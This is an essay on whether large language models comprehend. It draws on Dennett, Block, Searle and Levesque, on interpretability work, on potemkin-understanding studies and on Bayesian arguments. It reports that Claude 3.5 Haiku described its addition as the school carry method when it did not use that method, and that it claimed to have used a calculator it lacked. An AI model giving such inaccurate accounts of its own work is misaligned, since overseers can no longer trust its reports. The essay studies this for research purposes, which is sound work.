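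They also distinguish having a rule from finding a new one on the spot, which the ARC-AGI puzzles require. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Beckmann and Queloz wrote that models did worse at this than people. That is out of date for the original puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's "Claude Opus 5" (July 2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on them.

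### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied a smaller commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute for parts of it from 30 million features that people can more easily interpret. For a given question, they diagrammed which features activated which others, then tested the diagram by changing features in the original model. The model correctly named Austin as the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The diagram showed one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

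They used the same method to find out how the model adds 36 and 59, a case that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had first worked out in a companion paper. Two routes run at the same time:

| Route | Information about the two numbers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rough size | One is near 36 and the other near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | One ends in 6 and the other in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

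Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 picks out the right one. Here, 95 is 3 away from the estimate of 92, while 85 is 7 away. The last-digit route works like a look-up table of one-digit sums, which many people have also memorised. In their summary of the analysis, Beckmann and Queloz also mention a mechanism that supplies the last two digits together.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the model hadn't used it. The researchers checked whether the model had switched methods for this conversation, and found the same features behind the 95 as before. Training didn't require the model's explanations to match its calculations. The researchers think the two differ because the model learned to explain sums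 by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through adjustments to its weights that made its answers more accurate.

People often can't describe their own procedures either. A native English speaker puts adjectives in the right order without being able to state the rule, and nobody concludes that she doesn't understand English. So the model's false account of how it adds doesn't show that it fails to understand addition, only that it has a competence whose workings it doesn't comprehend. Dennett's caddis larva likewise builds its food sieve without comprehending how it works.

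The mismatch between the method a model uses and the one it describes affects how we judge understanding. A teacher asks a pupil to explain a sum because a pupil who can explain a method has probably used it and could use it again. This inference fails for the model. Its explanation is evidence that it has learned something about the school method, but not evidence of how it reached 95. Sensible explanations are therefore weaker evidence of comprehension from a model than from a child.

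The model's use of the same features in other contexts is better evidence. The last-digit feature for 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes. It was active again in a list of references, just before the model predicted the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, which contains the original sum of 36 + 59. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. In a line of computer code that multiplied 4 + 5 by 3, the model used the 9 to reach 27 and didn't give it as the answer.

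Unlike a pocket calculator, Claude 3.5 Haiku recognised that a list of references called for addition without being told to add. If understanding depends on abilities like this, the model understands more about addition than the calculator does, even if the calculator is more accurate. Lindsey and colleagues don't yet know how the model recognises that it needs to add. They also say that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the questions they tried, and that they chose their examples from those successes.

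### What a model can put into words

The model's explanation was invented in the addition case, but Lindsey and colleagues found that a model's statements about itself are sometimes accurate. When asked for the square root of 0.64, the model wrote out steps that matched its internal working. For the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, when it had apparently guessed.

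They also found a rough internal signal for whether the model has enough information to answer. When asked which sport a person plays, the model tends by default to reply that it can't answer. A familiar name like Michael Jordan suppresses this reply. The model gave the default reply for the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin, but when the researchers artificially activated the features for familiar names, it assigned him a sport, seemingly at random. The signal can also cause errors without intervention. The name of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher, was familiar to the model, and it credited him with a famous paper that he didn't write.

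The signal falls short of Davidson's idea of being wrong because it responds mainly to how familiar a name is, not to whether an answer is true. But the classifier, the orbit network and the adding network had no comparable signal.

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, about which of its internal states a model can report. They took the idea from a theory of the brain. We cannot describe most of what our brains do, such as adjusting posture. According to the theory, a small part of the brain's activity differs in being available to many processes at once, for speech, planning and deliberate reasoning.

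The researchers' new tool, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), measures the average effect of an internal state on the model's later output across many contexts, to identify the concepts that the model is ready to put into words (blog post, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting set of states the J-space and argue that it works like the brain's workspace. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) presents the comparison to general readers, starting from the difference between an image or plan that we can describe and control and the automatic processing that we can't.

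The psychologist Stanislas Dehaene and the neurologist Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory of the brain, write in their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the J-space lies in a band of layers in the middle of the model. They had discussed the work with Jack Lindsey over several rounds in May and June, and the report changed partly in response to their questions. It therefore received unusually close criticism before publication, though that isn't the same as another group repeating the experiments.

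A workspace would matter for comprehension even if it involved no experience. It would let one piece of information affect many tasks, and so supply the kind of connections that Brandom's parrot lacks. It would also answer part of Beckmann and Queloz's complaint that the mechanisms inside a model mostly work separately.

One test would be to check whether, when the model adds 36 and 59, the estimate near 92 and the final 5 lie inside the J-space. If both lie outside, the model couldn't have reported them, and it would be unsurprising that it described the school method instead. If they lie inside and the model still describes the school method, then being ready to be put into words is not enough for an accurate report. The lens finds what a model is inclined to mention, and a person can also be inclined to mention reasons that played no part in what she did.

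### Defining a concept and misapplying it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that a few exam questions can show that a student understands a concept only because people misunderstand it in a limited number of predictable ways. For example, suppose some people think the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables, some think any three-line poem is a haiku, and the rest know that the lines must have five, seven and five syllables. Asking whether a poem of five, eight and five syllables is a haiku is then enough to identify those who understand, because only they will say no.

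In the paper's notation, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that gives 1 for every example it accepts and 0 for every other, and f\* is the correct one. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have. A set of questions S is a *keystone* if it is a smallest set for which

f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S implies f = f\*, for all f in F_h

In the example, S contains one poem. But a language model may have an interpretation that is not in F_h. It could reject the poem with eight syllables in the middle line, yet accept a three-line poem about a frog with the wrong number of syllables in every line. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the sham villages of Russian legend. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme, supplied a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't.

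To measure how common this is, they chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and asked seven models to define each. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. For the concepts a model had defined correctly, the researchers then asked it to judge examples, produce new ones and edit existing ones. They double the error rates for judging examples, so that 1 means no better than guessing. Without the doubling, the shares of wrong answers were:

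| Task | All seven models | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge an example | 27.5% | 23.5% | 33% |
| Produce an example | 40% | 23% | 62% |
| Edit an example | 40% | 29% | 52% |

The models were from 2024 and early 2025, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, so these figures are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The researchers also didn't give the same tasks to people who could define the concepts. They judged from examples that people who understood a concept wouldn't make such mistakes. That judgment is convincing when the mistake is a word that plainly doesn't rhyme, but less so when the task is to decide whether a stranger's Reddit post shows a particular bias, as one of the tasks was.

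In a second experiment, each model gave an example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judged whether its example fit the concept. Guessing would produce contradictions 50% of the time. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but o3-mini only about 1.5%. So this inconsistency was a fault of particular models, not of language models in general.

In a third test, the models wrote new questions on a topic, answered them and marked the answers. Claude, for example, correctly said that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, but then marked this answer wrong. o3-mini also did badly on this test. Its score, doubled as before, was 0.66, compared with an average of 0.62. But the researchers also had each model mark answers that it had made slightly wrong on purpose. A model that approved everything would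 be wrong about half the time and score about 1, so high scores may partly reflect careless marking.

A conclusion about understanding also depends on the paper's definition, which requires f to equal f\* for every possible example. Under this definition, anyone who makes a single mistake about haikus does not understand the concept. The definition is useful for asking whether exams are valid, but it rules out partial understanding. The models were right about 72% of the examples they judged, which is well above guessing but far from mastery.

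Some of the mistakes may also be similar to ones people could make. A person deaf from birth could learn an accurate definition of a slant rhyme, in which the sounds nearly match, and still misjudge many pairs of words. Nobody would say that this person's grasp of the definition was fake. A text model similarly receives numbered tokens and no sounds. Lack of hearing doesn't explain mistakes in game theory, though, where the definition and the example both consist of words and numbers.

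### A transparent bag and a tower of discs

Language models began to pass false-belief tests, like the one about Sally's marble, around 2023. In one standard story, a character finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model should answer that she expects chocolate. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent. The character could now see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed the bag contained chocolate. Ullman concluded that such failures should count for more than a good average score.

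Pi and colleagues reanalysed these mistakes in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) and, according to Keller and Eisenmann, found that many came from gaps in what the models had learned about the physical world. A model that has not learned about transparent bags may not infer that the character sees what is inside one. When Pi's team added to the story that the character sees what is inside, many of the errors disappeared.

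A child who doesn't know the word "transparent" would also give the wrong answer, and we would blame her vocabulary. A language model can usually define the word, so it failed because it didn't connect transparency with sight when the story required it. That is still a gap in understanding, but it has more to do with how transparent bags work than with what beliefs are.

Results on newly written stories also point to an intermediate level. Keller and Eisenmann describe a study in which an assistant who didn't know the study's purpose wrote 40 false-belief tasks, so that no model could have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. On another new set of tests, it scored about ten percentage points below people. Their review dates from July 2026, but its results on these tests come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models.

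Shojaee and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They gave the models larger and larger versions of logic puzzles, and accuracy eventually fell to zero. According to Keller and Eisenmann, Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models don't think.

One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which you move a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, you move the top n − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and put the others back on top of it. The number of moves, T(n), is therefore 2T(n − 1) + 1, which comes to 2ⁿ − 1. Three discs take 7 moves, seven take 127 and ten take 1,023. The same short rule works for any number of discs, so it seems that anyone who has grasped it should be able to solve the puzzle at every size.

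But a solver can understand the rule and still make a mistake. If each move has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance of a perfect solution is 0.999 to the power of the number of moves. This chance is 88% for seven discs, 36% for ten and under 2% for twelve. A score that counts only perfect solutions would collapse even if the solver understood the puzzle equally well at every size. In a reply of June 2025, Alex Lawsen also objected that some solutions were too long for the models' output limits, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the study had no solution.

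Shojaee and colleagues reported that models did no better at the Tower of Hanoi when the instructions included the procedure for solving it. This suggests that the models had trouble carrying out a long procedure rather than understanding it. Researchers could test a model's understanding by giving it many different arrangements of the discs and asking only for the next move, or by asking it for a short program that solves the puzzle for any number of discs.

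### When a mistake shows that a concept is missing

Keller and Eisenmann use Shojaee's study and Ullman's as examples of a common misconception, that a system either has cognition at a human level or doesn't have it at all. They say that only someone who assumes this could conclude from a difference in performance that a model lacks the ability altogether. They point out that such abilities vary among people too. They also object to dwelling on a model's failures while dismissing its successes as memorised, because there is growing evidence that models generalise beyond their training data.

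Bürger and colleagues (2024) trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones using the internal states of a small model, Llama-3-8B, and the probe was right 94% of the time. So a model may contain information about whether a statement is true and still write something false because it fails to use that information.

Critics of machine understanding can reply that they don't need to assume understanding is all-or-nothing. Some mistakes are evidence that a concept is missing because hardly anyone who had it would make them. If a man says his brother is an only child, that remark counts for more than a hundred correct uses of "brother", which he could have picked up by copying others. Mancoridis and colleagues reason this way, as does Ullman when he gives failures more weight than average performance.

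This is a good argument, but it establishes less than the no-comprehension claim. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model could have no grasp of a concept, a partial grasp or a full one, and that we start by thinking these equally likely. We then see a mistake that people with a full grasp almost never make, and later a success on a new problem that the model couldn't have memorised:

| Grasp of the concept | Chance of making the mistake | Probability after the mistake | Chance of the new success | Probability after both |
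|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 66% | 0.10 | 24% |
| Partial | 0.30 | 33% | 0.60 | 72% |
| Full | 0.01 | 1% | 0.95 | 4% |

The mistake nearly rules out a full grasp, but a partial grasp remains quite likely, and the success makes a partial grasp the best explanation. A success that could easily be memorised would be only weak evidence of a grasp. If a model with no grasp had a 90% chance of succeeding, the probability of no grasp would stay at about 65%. So Ullman is right that a failure can outweigh many routine successes, but Keller and Eisenmann are also right that a success on something new can't simply be dismissed.

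Someone with an all-or-nothing view would delete the middle row. That leaves two poor explanations: either a model with a full grasp made a mistake that people with that grasp almost never make, or a model with no grasp solved a new problem by luck or a trick. The motley mix suggests what the trick could be, since a model could solve the new problem with a mechanism that has nothing to do with the concept. To find out whether it did, researchers have to look inside the model as well as at its answers, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they changed the last digit of a year.

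A mistake supports the conclusion that a model has no grasp at all only if even a slight grasp would prevent it. The transparent bag might confuse a small child too, so failing on it doesn't support that conclusion. Better evidence would be a model that did no better than guessing on every use of a concept, even after being told all the relevant facts. That model would score 1 for judging examples on the doubled scale that Mancoridis and colleagues use, and the worst of the seven models scored 0.66.

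## Whether growing competence counts against the no-comprehension claim

A single success on a new problem can make it more likely that a language model has some grasp of a concept. In the second step of his 2009 argument, Dennett writes that as successes accumulate and competence grows, the declaration that a machine comprehends nothing "sounds less and less persuasive". Taken literally, this describes how people react, and people can stop believing something that is true.

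Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, which imitated a psychiatrist, showed in the 1960s how simple a program can be and still seem to understand. Block explains in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that the program looks for key words, which Weizenbaum had ranked. "Father" ranks above "everybody", so if someone types "My father is afraid of everybody", it may ask what else comes to mind when they think of their father. If it finds no key word, it returns to an earlier remark or prints a stock reply. The program is about two hundred lines long, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

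By early 2023, the no-comprehension claim had become less widely accepted. *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) described a heated debate among AI researchers about whether the models understand language in any humanlike sense. But a loss of support doesn't by itself count against the claim. Growing competence does so only if it is evidence of comprehension.

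### Five new tasks

Bayes' rule gives a way to check when it is. Let N be the hypothesis that a machine comprehends nothing about some subject, and S the hypothesis that it comprehends at least some of it. After the machine succeeds at a task,

odds of N to S afterwards = odds beforehand × P(success | N) / P(success | S)

Suppose we start out 90% sure of N, so that the odds are 9 to 1. The machine then succeeds at five new tasks, and each success is twice as likely under S as under N. Each one therefore halves the odds:

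| Successes | Odds of N to S | Probability of N |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 1 | 9 to 2 | 82% |
| 2 | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| 3 | 9 to 8 | 53% |
| 4 | 9 to 16 | 36% |
| 5 | 9 to 32 | 22% |

Someone who began as a fairly firm sceptic should now think the machine probably comprehends something, even though no single success was strong evidence. This is a reasonable version of Dennett's second step. It also fits the fact that he names no achievement that would refute the sceptic, since the probability of the no-comprehension claim keeps falling but never reaches zero.

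Failures also count as evidence. If the machine has a 40% chance of success at each task under N and an 80% chance under S, its chance of failure is 60% under N and 20% under S, so each failure triples the odds of N. If it actually attempted eight tasks and failed three, the odds are 243 to 32 in favor of N, and the probability of N is back up to 88%. Someone who hears only about the five successes will therefore greatly underestimate N.

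The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent, which means that under either hypothesis, success at one doesn't make success at the next more likely. Real tasks are seldom like that. If all five are versions of one problem, a machine that solves one will solve the rest, and five successes are worth no more than one. Answers that were in the training data are worth even less. The third row of this table assumes that memory raises the chance of success at each task to 90% under N and 95% under S:

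| Situation | Chance of five successes under N | Chance of five successes under S | Probability of N afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent tasks | 1% | 33% | 22% |
| Five versions of one task | 40% | 80% | 82% |
| Answers probably in the training data | 59% | 77% | 87% |
| Success equally likely either way | Same as under S | Same as under N | 90% |

A perfect score can even favour N slightly. Perhaps a machine with no comprehension has a 40% chance of having a trick that solves all five tasks, while a machine with some comprehension has to solve each task separately and has only a 33% chance of getting them all right. A perfect score would then raise the probability of N to 92%.

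The last row of the table is Searle's position. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, he holds that a computer's seeming understanding is only "as-if". A program's rules determine its answers, and the same rules give the same answers whether or not anything understands them. On this view, the probability of N stays at 90% after any number of successes.

Growing competence counts against the no-comprehension claim unless a machine is equally likely to succeed with or without comprehension. Showing that it could succeed without comprehension is not enough. A man could call forty coin tosses correctly by luck, but the chance is about one in a trillion, so if he did it we would suspect something other than luck. Searle has a better reason for treating success as equally likely either way, because if we know a machine's program, we can work out its answers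 in advance and learn nothing from seeing them. But nobody can tell how a large language model works from its billions of weights, so its answers are still evidence about what kind of program it is. They are also evidence of comprehension only if comprehension depends on the kind of program, which Searle denies.

The factor of two is the most doubtful number in the example. Teachers can compare how pupils who understand fractions and pupils who have only memorised the answers do on new problems. Nobody can make this comparison with machines, because there is no group of machines that everyone agrees comprehends something. Researchers can measure the factor for a narrower hypothesis, such as that a network has an internal model. The network that learned to add on a clock face did well on new pairs only once its dials had taken over from memory, so this success was excellent evidence of the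 dials. But no score can settle how much the dials have to do with comprehension.

### A list of every conversation

How likely success is under N also depends on what besides comprehension could produce it. The simplest alternative is stored replies, and Block imagined a machine that uses almost nothing else. A large team of programmers lists every possible conversation, up to an hour of typing, in which one side always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When you type a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When you reply, it does the same with the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

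For an hour, you could not tell this machine from a sensible person, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once, going second against one and first against the other. The man may play brilliantly, but only because he copies each grandmaster's moves to the other board.

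Language models raise a milder form of this worry. *Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) tested whether people could tell Dennett's answers to philosophical questions from those of a model trained on his writings. On two of the ten questions, experts chose one of the model's answers more often than his. This is impressive, but much of the intelligence in those answers was presumably Dennett's.

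Block concludes that sensible conversation doesn't guarantee intelligence (by which he means thought or reason), because what goes on inside also matters. Dennett's second step can survive this, since evidence need not be a guarantee. Smoke is evidence of fire even though smoke machines exist. But unlike a smoke machine, Block's machine could hardly be built. He calculates that if there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, and an hour's conversation takes a hundred of them, the machine would have to deal with 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Storing just one reply to each remark, as he suggests in another version, would help because only the questioner's fifty sentences would multiply, but that still leaves 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

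Block replies that his machine need only be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity for sensible conversation, and one conceivable counterexample refutes a definition. He adds that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, in which case the tapes could fit into a head. This is a fair reply about definitions, but in the evidential version of the second step, a machine that nobody could build does not raise the chance of success under N.

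### Adding from a book

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), Levesque replies to Searle with an argument centred on the size of the list. He replaces the Chinese Room with a Summation Room, where a person who can't add receives twenty ten-digit numbers and has to return their sum.

Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on for twenty levels. The first number on the list tells the person which chapter to open, the second which section, and so on until they reach the sum. Levesque agrees with Searle that this person isn't adding. But Book A needs (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries, and he puts the number of atoms in the universe at only about 10¹⁰⁰. A smaller book with 10²⁰ entries, which he thought was about the most anyone could then store, would have a one in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of covering a random list.

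Book B is a pamphlet with a table of a hundred entries, one for each pair of digits, and instructions for working through the columns from the right. To add 47, 38 and 29, the person looks up 7 and 8, finds 15, and uses the table again to add the 9, which makes 24. They write down the 4 and carry the 2. In the next column, 2, 4, 3 and 2 make 11, so the answer is 114. For twenty ten-digit numbers, the procedure takes 600 look-ups in the same table.

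Levesque says that someone who has memorised Book B literally knows how to add. They can add only lists of this size, but one more page would extend the method to lists of any length. The size of the table doesn't matter either, since a person with a better memory could use a table of all pairs of two-digit numbers and add two columns at a time. He argues that any device that gets these sums right has to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and combine the results, and that we would call this addition however odd the method. Since an unrestricted conversation in Chinese is far more complex than a sum, he thinks it ludicrous to suppose that a trick could produce one.

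His argument rules out pure storage. A device that can add any twenty ten-digit numbers has to compute the sums, because a table of all the answers would be too large to exist. The same is true of language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of a hundred tokens, and even a model with a trillion weights stores only 10¹² numbers. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) also denies that training produces a table of ready-made completions. Lin counts it as a misconception that the models have "no understanding at all", and also that they think like humans. But Lin recommends describing them by the tasks they can reliably perform, which a sceptic about comprehension could also do.

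The argument doesn't rule out computing without comprehension. Levesque says that the person with Book B may never have heard of addition and need not connect the procedure with numbers. This person is in much the same position as the machine that adds strokes on a tape, which also computes and which Dennett calls absolutely ignorant. So the step from Book A to Book B replaces storage with a general procedure, but it leaves open what the procedure has to do with understanding.

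Block also imagines a computer that starts from the position and velocity of every particle in your body, calculates how the light from a screen would affect them, and prints whatever you would have typed. It needs no list of conversations, because it solves the same equations over and over. Block thinks the computer isn't doing philosophy when it prints your philosophy, though he admits that this takes some discussion. This example is less convincing than the list, because the calculation would reproduce everything about how your brain is organised, and a gradualist could say that this organisation is what comprehension requires.

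Block and Levesque agree more than their conclusions suggest. Levesque ends by siding with Turing and calling behaviour the real issue, but he uses behaviour to find out about the procedure behind it. If someone has to rule out impossibly large tables to show that a machine is really adding, then the procedure matters. For anyone who thinks, as Freeborn does, that comprehension consists partly in having a compact internal model, Levesque's argument makes success on a wide range of new problems much better evidence of comprehension than it would be if lists could be any size. The argument changes nothing for Searle, because Book B is only another set of rules.

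### Rising scores and new questions

The size of the list also depends on the range of questions. A machine can pass a fixed exam of fifty questions with a list of fifty answers, but twenty random ten-digit numbers have almost certainly never appeared together before, so a list is unlikely to include them. Test scores are therefore good evidence only if the questions are new to the machine.

The original ARC-AGI puzzles, which use coloured grids, show how fast scores can rise. In 2025 Beckmann and Queloz wrote that models still did worse on them than people did. By July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported a score of 97.5% for one model.

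The speed of the rise matters less than Dennett's phrase "grows and grows" suggests. The models that did worse than people and the one that scored 97.5% are different machines, each with its own odds of comprehending. If the later one had the same abilities but had come after thirty years of slow progress, we would have just as much reason to think it comprehends. Growth does affect what we should expect of the next machine and how often sceptics have to reconsider.

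In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue that newly written questions are still the best safeguard against memorised answers, since companies rarely disclose their training data. But they find it hard to say how new a question has to be. Changing the names in a false-belief story is clearly not enough, while changing the plot might be. The ARC-AGI puzzles raise the same difficulty, because developers could have trained their models on similar grids once they knew the type of test. Such practice isn't cheating, and people also understand algebra better after doing a lot of it. But a narrow routine for such puzzles would also produce high scores, so the tasks are less independent than they look. The score also counts only finished grids, so it is no evidence that the model could explain the rule behind them.

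### Assuming what is in dispute

A sceptic can complain that Dennett begs the question by calling impressive devices "undeniable examples" of partial comprehension when that is what the sceptic denies. The complaint is fair against his first step. Definitions don't help much either. Antikythera's *Learning*, a chapter on neural networks, equates modelling data with understanding its structure. On this definition, a network that can fill in the missing half of a photograph of a banana understands something about how bananas look, but a critic will find another word for what the network lacks.

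The evidential version of the second step can avoid the charge. It can start with odds that strongly favour the sceptic and revise them as machines succeed. But it needs a reason to think that success is more likely with some comprehension than with none, and that reason can't simply be that successful machines comprehend.

Grzankowski and colleagues make the same complaint about sceptics. (Two of the four work at Google, which builds language models.) They discuss the argument that a model only predicts the next token, or only multiplies matrices, so we needn't suppose that it believes or understands anything. This argument works only if the mechanical explanation competes with one that appeals to belief or understanding, and the simpler explanation is better. Brain cells explain what people do, but most of us don't conclude that beliefs play no part. Predicting the next word after "All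 men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is itself a reasoning task, however the model does it.

They also point out that "it predicts the next token" is true of a model whatever it prints, so we can't use it to work out which problems the model will solve, or to assign a value to P(success | N) in Bayes' rule. We can with a more specific hypothesis, such as that the model relies on superficial patterns. Such a model should fail when someone changes a detail, as models did with Ullman's transparent bag.

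They accept that the simple explanation is sometimes enough. A model trained on people's descriptions of pain will produce such descriptions whether or not it feels any, so they aren't evidence that it does. The simple explanation is also enough for a definition of "haiku" that appears in thousands of textbooks, but it is much less plausible for a correct answer to a problem that nobody has published.

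Their own view, modest inflationism, lets us attribute beliefs to language models in an undemanding sense. A model would believe that Turin is in Italy if it had an internal state with that content which affected its behaviour in the way beliefs usually do. They recognise that this could be trivial, because a weak enough definition can make any claim true. They reply that such a state would belong to a real mental kind, even if human belief involves more. A sceptic can turn their own charge against them here, because whether so simple a state is mental at all is part of the dispute. They also give some weight to how naturally people talk about models as if they had minds, although they accept that people can be wrong about simple chatbots like ELIZA. They have usefully removed some bad arguments for N, but that isn't evidence for S.

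### Moving the standard

Gradualists in turn accuse sceptics of changing the standard by saying that a task requires understanding until a machine can do it, and then denying that it does. Block discusses a similar objection, that he has merely given "intelligent" a new meaning by making it depend on what happens inside the machine. He answers that our ordinary concept always allowed for misleading performances, such as that of the man who copies the moves of two grandmasters.

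Sometimes it is right to change the standard for evidence of comprehension. ELIZA showed that a machine can keep up a short, sympathetic conversation with a few simple rules. Anyone who had thought this very unlikely should have raised P(success | N), the probability of success without comprehension, and stopped treating such conversations as good evidence of comprehension. But it is wrong to raise that probability just because a machine has succeeded. Someone who said in 2025 that a machine without comprehension had a 5% chance of solving nearly all the ARC-AGI grid puzzles can't say 95% now, unless they have found out how it could be done without comprehension. The easiest way to avoid this mistake is to write down the probability before the test.

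The accusation doesn't apply to every sceptic. In *Language Writ Large*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad denies that language models understand and asks how they can then perform so remarkably. He hasn't obviously changed his demands to keep machines out. Levesque cites a 1989 paper by Harnad when discussing whether a test of intelligence should go beyond conversation, for example to perceiving and acting in the world. Searle can't have moved the standard either, because he never offered one that a program could meet. But if success is equally likely with or without comprehension, then so is failure, and Searle can't use a model's silly mistakes as evidence that it understands nothing.

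Gradualists can make a similar mistake when a machine fails. Grzankowski and colleagues give a good excuse for models that miscount the letter *r* in "strawberry". The models receive the word as tokens like "str", "aw" and "berry", not as single letters, and people knew about tokens independently of this failure. But if someone always finds an excuse after the fact, S becomes as safe from evidence as Searle's version of N.

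### Dennett's later caution

Dennett's own expectations for machines were modest. In *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (2015), he wrote that the Singularity, a moment when AI surpasses its creators and takes over the world, has "the earmarks of an urban legend". In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he wrote that he still thought deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, would not produce anything like superhuman intelligence in the next fifty years.

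*How humans became intelligent*, The Economist's review of the book, reports that he expected computers to become more competent but doubted that they would soon develop genuine comprehension. He thought they lacked the autonomy and social practices that had nurtured it in people. This is compatible with the 2009 paper, where he credited machines only with partial comprehension, but it limits the second step. If comprehension grows out of running one's own life among other people, a machine could become far better at mathematics without comprehending much more. Competence at more tasks of the same kind would then count for less than new kinds of competence, such as finding and correcting one's own mistakes or dealing with people who disagree.

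Dennett makes a more generous suggestion in the same book. Google Translate has a lot of data about the words that occur near "knife", among them "cut", "sharp", "butter" and "whittle". He asks whether this might connect the word with the world in some way, since most of us have no better connection for "messenger RNA" or "Higgs boson". The comparison is good up to a point, but, as with squid, people can connect what they read about bosons with things they have handled, which a program trained only on text can't do. If Dennett is right, the program has the kind of grasp of knives that we have of bosons, and that would still be partial comprehension.

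In his last years, Dennett worried more about how machines affect people than about what they comprehend. Crooked Timber (2023) quotes an essay in which he compares AI systems that can pass for human with counterfeit money, because both undermine the trust that society depends on. In The Spectator's *Daniel Dennett’s last interview* (2024), which appeared a week after his death, he dismisses the prospect of conscious machines enslaving us with "Yawn!" and returns to counterfeit people. He doesn't discuss in the interview whether language models understand anything. According to The Economist, he was already worried in 2017 that people would overestimate the intelligence of their machines. A good enough counterfeit would make the no-comprehension claim unpersuasive even if the claim were true.
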